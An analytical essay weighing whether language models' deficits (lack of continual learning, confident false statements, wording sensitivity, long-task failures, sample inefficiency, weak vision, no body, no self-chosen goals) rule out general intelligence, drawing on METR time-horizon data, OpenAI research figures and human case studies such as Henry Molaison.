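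A defender can take Molaison's case as a counterexample to the claim that general intelligence requires continual learning. He stopped acquiring lasting knowledge after his surgery, but hardly anyone would say that he stopped being generally intelligent. On this reading, a language model is in the same position after its release, and in some ways a better one, because it can keep days of material in its context window, while Molaison lost track within minutes of turning his attention elsewhere.

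A critic can answer that Molaison's test result is weaker evidence than it seems, because people finish an intelligence test in one sitting and hardly need to form lasting memories to do it. His daily life did require them, and there the loss was devastating. On this view, his case shows that a person can score excellently on short tasks and still be unable to manage their own affairs, which is what Patel says about language models.

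The critic can also point out that Molaison learned continually until his operation. He acquired a language, a sense of other people and a working knowledge of the world from his own experience. A person who had never been able to keep a memory would have none of these. But a language model also acquired its abilities by learning, during training. If a machine had learned from its own experience for 27 years, and its frozen weights happened to match those of a model trained on text, the two would behave identically from then on in the same harness. It would be strange to call only one of them generally intelligent, unless intelligence depends on a system's history as well as on what it can do.

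That history can still be useful evidence. Molaison had everyday competence from years of learning in the ordinary world, while training on text may leave gaps in unexpected places. If so, the critic should name those gaps and test for them, since they are separate from the inability to learn after training.

The comparison is also inexact because Molaison could still learn some skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, and he improved over several days without remembering that he had done it before. Burnell and colleagues note that in people, the ability to learn skills can be separate from the ability to learn facts. A frozen model with a notebook has roughly the opposite abilities to Molaison's. It can look up what happened yesterday, but it keeps nothing from practice except what it wrote down.

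### Verdicts on the four tests

| Test | Today's systems | Systems of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Aids | Notes and long contexts supply part of the ability, mainly for what someone can put into words | Better use of notes could supply more, but perhaps not skills that need practice |
| Breadth | Wide for jobs that build on months of experience, narrow for single requests | The same, unless other people keep the records the work depends on |
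| Scaling | Longer contexts delay the loss | Size alone won't make fixed weights change, though it may improve the use of notes |
| Cause | Forgetting, cost and a preference for predictable products | No known proof rules out continual learning in neural networks, but nobody has shown it at the human level |

The inability to become competent at unfamiliar work over months, as most people can, is a better candidate for a disqualifier than the deficit as commonly stated, that a model's weights don't change after training. Fixed weights are a poor disqualifier because they are only a mechanism, and a system that learned a job perfectly well through its notes would be no less general for having them. Today's systems probably do lack the ability to learn unfamiliar work over months, since even the best of them learn only part of what they could from experience over far shorter periods.

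Whether the inability to learn after training disqualifies today's systems depends on whether general intelligence includes the ability to keep learning new skills. ARC Prize's definition of AGI includes it, so today's systems don't meet that definition. A drawback of the definition is that Molaison doesn't meet it either. Anyone who considers him generally intelligent because of what he could still do should treat the same deficit in a machine as severe but not disqualifying, and judge the machine by its other abilities. On either view, the forecast that systems of this kind will never learn on the job is much weaker, because Composer's weights already change with use. Such learning still has to be made quick, individual and safe.

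## Other deficits critics cite

Critics cite seven other deficits. None makes as strong a case against general intelligence as the inability to learn on the job. Overconfidence and trouble with long tasks come closest, because they affect so much ordinary work. The best evidence for several of the seven concerns models from 2025 and may not apply to later ones.

### False statements made with confidence

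Language models state falsehoods in the same assured tone as facts. The Yale Review describes systems that summarise real books accurately and summarise nonexistent ones with the same confidence.

Chen and colleagues' comparison with human false memory is fair up to a point. In 1995 the psychologists Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott had people study lists of related words, such as *bed*, *rest* and *awake*. Many later felt sure they had seen *sleep*, which wasn't on the list. A model that invents a plausible reference makes much the same mistake, filling a gap with something that would usually belong there.

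People and models differ more when they have to weigh evidence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that in Loru and colleagues' study of news sources, the models tended to give confident ratings even when the input explicitly flagged the evidence as uncertain.

An error rate depends on both how much a system knows and how well it recognises what it doesn't know. Suppose systems A and B each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. A guesses at the other 30 and gets them all wrong, while B declines 25 of them and gets 5 wrong. With a search engine, each can find the answers to 88 questions. A now makes 12 errors, and B makes 2 if it still declines five out of every six questions it can't answer. Search has removed most of A's errors, but A still makes more than twice as many as B made without search. To find out whether a system can tell what it knows from what it is guessing, researchers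 have to record what it declines to answer as well as what it gets wrong, with and without search.

Newer models had not obviously improved at this by 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same 4 points out of 10 for recalling facts fluently and without invention, though such a coarse score could hide some progress. Part of the cause may be the way developers score answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with probability p of being right is then worth

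p − c(1 − p)

so guessing pays whenever p is greater than c / (1 + c). With no penalty, even a wild guess is worth making. With a penalty of three points, a guess pays only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. If a model trained with such a penalty became properly cautious, the fault lay in the objective. Quattrociocchi and colleagues suspect something deeper, that models put plausibility in the place of evaluating evidence. In that case the overconfidence should return whenever the model meets an unfamiliar subject.

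Making false statements is by itself a narrow shortfall, since people make them too, and the theorem that every model must be wrong somewhere also applies to people. A complete inability to tell knowledge from guesswork would be far more serious, because it would make any unchecked work unreliable. But Loru and colleagues found that models were worse than people at adjusting their confidence in one setting, which is a much smaller deficit.

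### Familiar problems in unfamiliar words

Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but someone who wrongly subtracts the five smaller kiwis gets 185. According to The Yale Review, all the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on the altered problems.

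Critics infer that the models had matched the original problems to patterns from their training without understanding them. The Yale Review gives two older cases that make this plausible. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming questions from before its 2021 training cutoff and much worse on later ones. In 2018, researchers reported that a network classified skin lesions accurately partly by detecting rulers, which doctors had more often placed beside malignant lesions. Good results on familiar material can therefore come from something other than the ability being tested.

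The Apple result is too old to show how the models of late 2026 behave. A repeat would need controls that make the result easier to interpret. School problems seldom contain irrelevant facts, so a solver may reasonably assume that the kiwis' size matters. If the errors disappeared when the instructions warned that some details might be irrelevant, the original wording would have been an auxiliary factor. People should take the same test, since pupils also subtract numbers just because they appear in the problem.

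Researchers could also word each problem five ways and count how often a model solves all five versions. Suppose it gets 90% of the answers right overall. If its success depends only on the problem, it will solve all five versions of 90% of the problems. If it instead has an independent 90% chance of solving each version, it will solve all five for only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the problems. Reporting only the average score would hide this difference.

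Models can also fail to combine familiar steps, as Lee's test with two rearrangements showed, but writing out the steps nearly always fixed this.

A system that could handle only problems in familiar words would fail at most real work, where requests come in many different wordings. Today's systems clearly can do more than that. Critics have shown that performance varies somewhat with wording, which makes a system less reliable but doesn't rule out general intelligence unless this variation turns out to be much greater than people's. The evidence is also too old to be a good basis for a forecast.

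### Losing the thread on long tasks

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that current models struggle with reasoning over long periods. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something close to this. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time people need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. It describes how hard the tasks are, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the ones they can complete.

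In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The 80% horizon is much shorter, at 3 hours and 6 minutes according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, or 4 hours according to writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. For comparison, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes on an earlier and smaller set of tasks.

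METR's curve makes it possible to estimate how task length trades off against reliability. If h is the 50% horizon, t the time a person needs and p the model's chance of success, then

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)ᵏ

where k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Mythos, a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours give a k of about 0.84. The same curve would put its 98% horizon at roughly ten minutes. METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of the method, points out that some work isn't worth automating below 98% reliability. The note also warns that measuring horizons of 99% or more would take a much larger and better benchmark, so the ten minutes is only an illustration of how steep the trade-off is.

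Much of the difficulty with long tasks seems to come from particular tasks that a model can't do, whatever their length. The phrase "losing the thread" suggests instead that a model goes wrong at random, with more chances to do so in a longer task. If the chance of a fatal slip were the same in every hour, the 80% horizon would be about 32% of the 50% horizon, and Mythos would reach 80% on tasks of about 5 hours. That is somewhat longer than either reported figure. METR's results for GPT-5 also fit random slips poorly. On tasks near its horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

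These measurements are imprecise. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in May. In a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that uncertainty about how long people need to complete the tasks may have inflated the strongest models' 50% horizons. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. It might also raise the 80% horizons by about 20%. If those corrections applied to Mythos, its 50% horizon would be about 11 hours and its 80% horizon about 3.7 hours.

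Multiplying task length by the same factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Even when the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, early doublings may require less improvement than later ones.

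METR published new measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

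### Long tasks in real research

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks all have clear instructions and a success criterion that a program can check, and none requires cooperation with other people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, reports how often the company's agents completed its research tasks without help. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied widely by kind of work. They were 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code to run finished models.

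Naam argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly wrong about real work. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. He also finds that the task length at which agents reach 80% success at OpenAI has grown far more slowly than forecasters predicted.

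OpenAI's figures suggest that the speed of progress depends on the reliability required. If 170 and 340 minutes represent the two ranges of task length, a curve like METR's can pass through both success rates for a given month. The 50% horizon then rises from about 51 minutes in March to 133 in October, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because each curve is based on only two points, and 15-minute tasks are far shorter than the tasks behind those points. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved. Still, a defender who describes rapid growth and a critic who describes slow growth could both be right about the same agents.

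Aids are hard to judge here because dividing a long project into manageable pieces is part of the ability, so a manager who does this for an agent supplies some of the planning the agent lacks. METR also notes that halving the number of times an agent needs help may not halve the human work, since the remaining failures will probably be more complex. The deficit is broad, as most jobs include projects lasting days or weeks. But it is shrinking, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, and better reasoning and use of tools. None of these is obviously beyond the current kind of system.

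Today's systems do not meet a definition of general intelligence that requires reliably completing an unfamiliar month-long project. But a person who worked brilliantly for a day and always needed a supervisor for anything longer would still count as generally intelligent, so this deficit is better described as severe than disqualifying.

### Needing far more examples than people

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental, The Yale Review reports. A familiar sign of this is that people learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that models need.

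Defenders often reply that a child doesn't start from nothing. Evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, and they count its trials as part of human training. But evolution could have passed on only a limited amount of knowledge, because the human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up about 2,700 times as much space. The genome can't hold as many facts as the model, though it could hold the plan for a brain that learns quickly.

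If so, evolution is more like developers' search for good architectures and training methods than like training on text. We would still need to explain why children learn so quickly, and current training methods still lack whatever makes this possible. Evolution also had little time to prepare people specifically for reading, algebra or driving, yet they learn these from comparatively few examples.

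A better way to judge a finished system is to compare a trained model with an educated adult when both face something new. Models can sometimes learn a task from worked examples in a prompt, and GPT-6 Astra, with its earlier reasoning available, needed fewer moves than the human baseline in unfamiliar games. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models generally need thousands of examples. However, this learning takes place within a session, in games with fixed rules, and may not extend to the skills of a particular workplace.

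Developers can make up for the deficit by collecting or generating more examples if they know in advance what a system will need. A system that works quickly and cheaply can also try a thousand times before it succeeds if a program can check each attempt, but not when each attempt annoys a client or endangers a patient. How broad the deficit is therefore depends on how many tasks offer neither plentiful examples nor room for repeated failure.

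Researchers could measure the effect of scaling by counting how many examples successive models need to reach the same score on newly invented tasks. A fall from 1,000 examples to 300 and then to 100 would be strong evidence against Sutskever's view that there is no easy fix. Higher scores that come from ever more training data would not be evidence against it.

A finished system that has difficulty learning new work from a few examples has a real deficit, no matter what it took to train. But this deficit overlaps so much with the lack of continual learning that critics shouldn't count the two as separate grounds for denying that a system has general intelligence.

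### Seeing and judging space

METR reported in a January note that models had fairly similar time horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required using a computer by sight, partly because of poor vision. In the same note, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on its usual tasks. If the same ratio applied to that model, its horizon on visual tasks would be about 3 to 7 minutes.

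A gap of this size could close fairly soon. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, from different starting points. A factor of 40 is a little over five doublings, and a factor of 100 is between six and seven. If the horizon doubles every four to seven months, visual tasks lag behind software by roughly two to four years. This estimate assumes that vision keeps improving at that rate, which could easily change if developers change what they train.

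These results are compatible with models' success on visual puzzles, where Gemini 3 Pro already scored above the human average. Developers usually give a model those puzzles as grids of numbers, so it doesn't have to find the objects in a picture first. It can therefore reason well about a grid and still click the wrong button on a crowded screen.

Researchers can separate perception from spatial reasoning by giving a model exact measurements instead of an image. Suppose the question is whether a sofa will fit round the corner of a hallway. If the model fails with a photograph but succeeds with the dimensions, its problem is perception. If it fails with both, it probably lacks some spatial reasoning.

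Poor vision is a narrow shortfall, even if it makes many products less useful. Blind people do office work with screen readers, and a model can often get the same information as text. A system that couldn't reason about space would have a more serious deficit, because it would struggle with tasks from packing a box to planning a journey. Blind people can reason about space, so their example doesn't show that a system can be generally intelligent without that ability. The METR results mainly concern perception, so they can't establish that today's systems have this deficit.

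### Having no body

Some critics cite the lack of a body. As The Yale Review presents their case, people learn by moving around, intervening in the world and seeing what happens, whereas a language model learns by predicting text others have written. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence".

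Chen and colleagues respond with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who for much of his life communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. According to Johnson, they conclude that intelligence should not require motor abilities. Hawking's case is good evidence that a person can be intelligent without being able to move, but weak evidence that intelligence can develop without a body, because he moved normally throughout childhood and fell ill only as a young man. He could also see, hear and feel for the rest of his life.

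Children with severe forms of spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease of the nerves that control movement, are a better test. Some never crawl or walk, yet they typically develop normal intelligence, so extensive movement is evidently not necessary for developing intelligence either. The example doesn't show that a mind could develop from text alone, because these children still have their senses and can ask other people to act for them.

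Critics can test a trained model for an ability without first settling whether that ability requires bodily experience. If it does, the model will lack it. A model that has the ability would show that the theory about how minds must develop was wrong. LeCun and Browning's forecast also concerns training on language alone, so it could be true without applying to the many systems now trained on images and sound too.

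Connecting a model to a robot supplies a body but not the skill to control it. METR's note estimates that Claude 4.5 Sonnet has a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. This is one activity and an older model, but the result suggests that models lack physical competence as well as bodies. The breadth of the deficit depends on which tasks count. Lacking a body rules out nursing and plumbing, but Hendrycks and colleagues leave bodily skills out of their definition altogether. Under any definition that concerns cognitive abilities, having no body is a narrow shortfall.

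### Having no goals of their own

Language models normally wait for someone to give them a task. The Yale Review says that they have no self-generated desires or motivations, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that they depend on people to formulate tasks, evaluate results and correct mistakes. These are different deficits, because a system could be able to choose its own goals but not keep pursuing them, or the reverse.

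Chen and colleagues compare models with the Oracle of Delphi. An oracle that spoke only when visitors consulted it, but always answered well, would seem intelligent even though it never started anything. The example makes it plausible that intelligence doesn't require initiative, but it is weak evidence because the oracle's good answers are assumed. The historical oracle was also a priestess, who had goals like anyone else.

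Patients with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, provide a more convincing test. Neurologists have described some who sit for hours without starting anything and report little on their minds. When prompted, they can answer questions and solve problems, and several have scored normally on intelligence tests. By the same-deficit rule, a lack of initiative does not rule out general intelligence. A critic can object that these patients had ordinary goals while growing up, but the reply is the same as in Henry Molaison's case.

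The patients' cases don't show that a system can be generally intelligent if it can't work out what a task requires. An agent told to improve a hospital's appointment system must decide whom to consult, what to measure and when to abandon a bad idea. Choosing these intermediate goals is part of solving the problem. Designing a useful evaluation also requires a sense of what is worth finding out, so the METR staff's verdict on the models' evaluation designs suggests that models are still weak at formulating open-ended research problems, even when someone else has set the overall aim.

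A harness can supply persistence by storing an instruction and restarting the model until the work is done. This removes the deficit if the critic wanted a lasting goal, but not if the critic wanted a goal the system had chosen. Systems may also lack self-chosen goals because companies prefer predictable products. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues see growing autonomy as a reason for responsible design and shared governance, but not as a contribution to intelligence. They are right that choosing final goals doesn't add to intelligence, but the skill of choosing sensible intermediate goals is part of it, and a severe lack of that skill would be a much better candidate for ruling out general intelligence.

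### Seven deficits against four tests

In the table, "clear" means the evidence or the nature of the deficit settles the answer. "Disputed" means the answer depends on how one reads the evidence or defines the deficit. "Unmeasured" means the studies described above don't measure current systems well enough to apply the test.

| Deficit | Aids | Breadth | Scaling | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident false statements | Unmeasured | Clear: broad where nobody checks the work | Unmeasured | Disputed |
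| Trouble with new wordings | Disputed | Disputed | Unmeasured | Disputed |
| Trouble with long tasks | Disputed | Clear: broad | Clear: shrinking, but slowly at high reliability | Unmeasured |
| Need for many examples | Disputed | Disputed | Unmeasured | Disputed |
| Weak vision and spatial reasoning | Unmeasured | Disputed | Clear for vision: shrinking | Unmeasured |
| No body | Disputed | Disputed | Clear: size can't supply one | Clear: developers build models without one |
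| No goals of their own | Disputed | Disputed | Unmeasured | Disputed |

The tests give the most clearly conflicting results on long tasks. The deficit affects a large share of real work, so it is a serious weakness in the systems of 2026. But it has shrunk quickly, so it is weak evidence that such systems will never manage long projects. Critics can resolve the conflict by specifying whether they mean today's systems or future ones. Even then, someone forecasting when agents will replace employees should look at the 80% horizon or a higher one, where progress appears slowest in OpenAI's figures.

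A model's lack of a body passes the test of persistence, because making the model larger or training it on more text will not change that. But it is weak evidence against general intelligence, because people who can hardly move are no less intelligent for it.

For overconfidence, the tests of aids and breadth can give different results. A search engine may remove most of a system's errors on published facts but leave its overconfidence just as broad in work where the answer isn't online. To judge the deficit, an evaluator has to choose tasks on which search can't help.

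Several of the seven deficits may also share a cause. A month-long project requires learning from early mistakes, doing so from few examples, and noticing when a conclusion rests on a guess. A system that could do these things would probably improve at long tasks without separate work on them. Critics who list long tasks, inefficient learning, overconfidence and the lack of continual learning as four independent failures may therefore be counting part of the same weakness more than once. If so, a single advance in learning could remove several items from the list, and a forecast that treats each as a separate obstacle would overestimate the time until general intelligence.

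On present evidence, none of the seven deficits is by itself a principled reason to rule out general intelligence. The strongest candidates are narrower than the usual complaints: being unable to recognise one's own ignorance, to reason about space without relying on sight, or to choose sensible steps towards a given aim. Current models are imperfect at all three, but to rule out general intelligence on these grounds, critics would need to show that the deficits are far outside the human range. Predicting how an ability will change requires repeated measurements of it in successive models, which so far exist mainly for the length of tasks models can complete.
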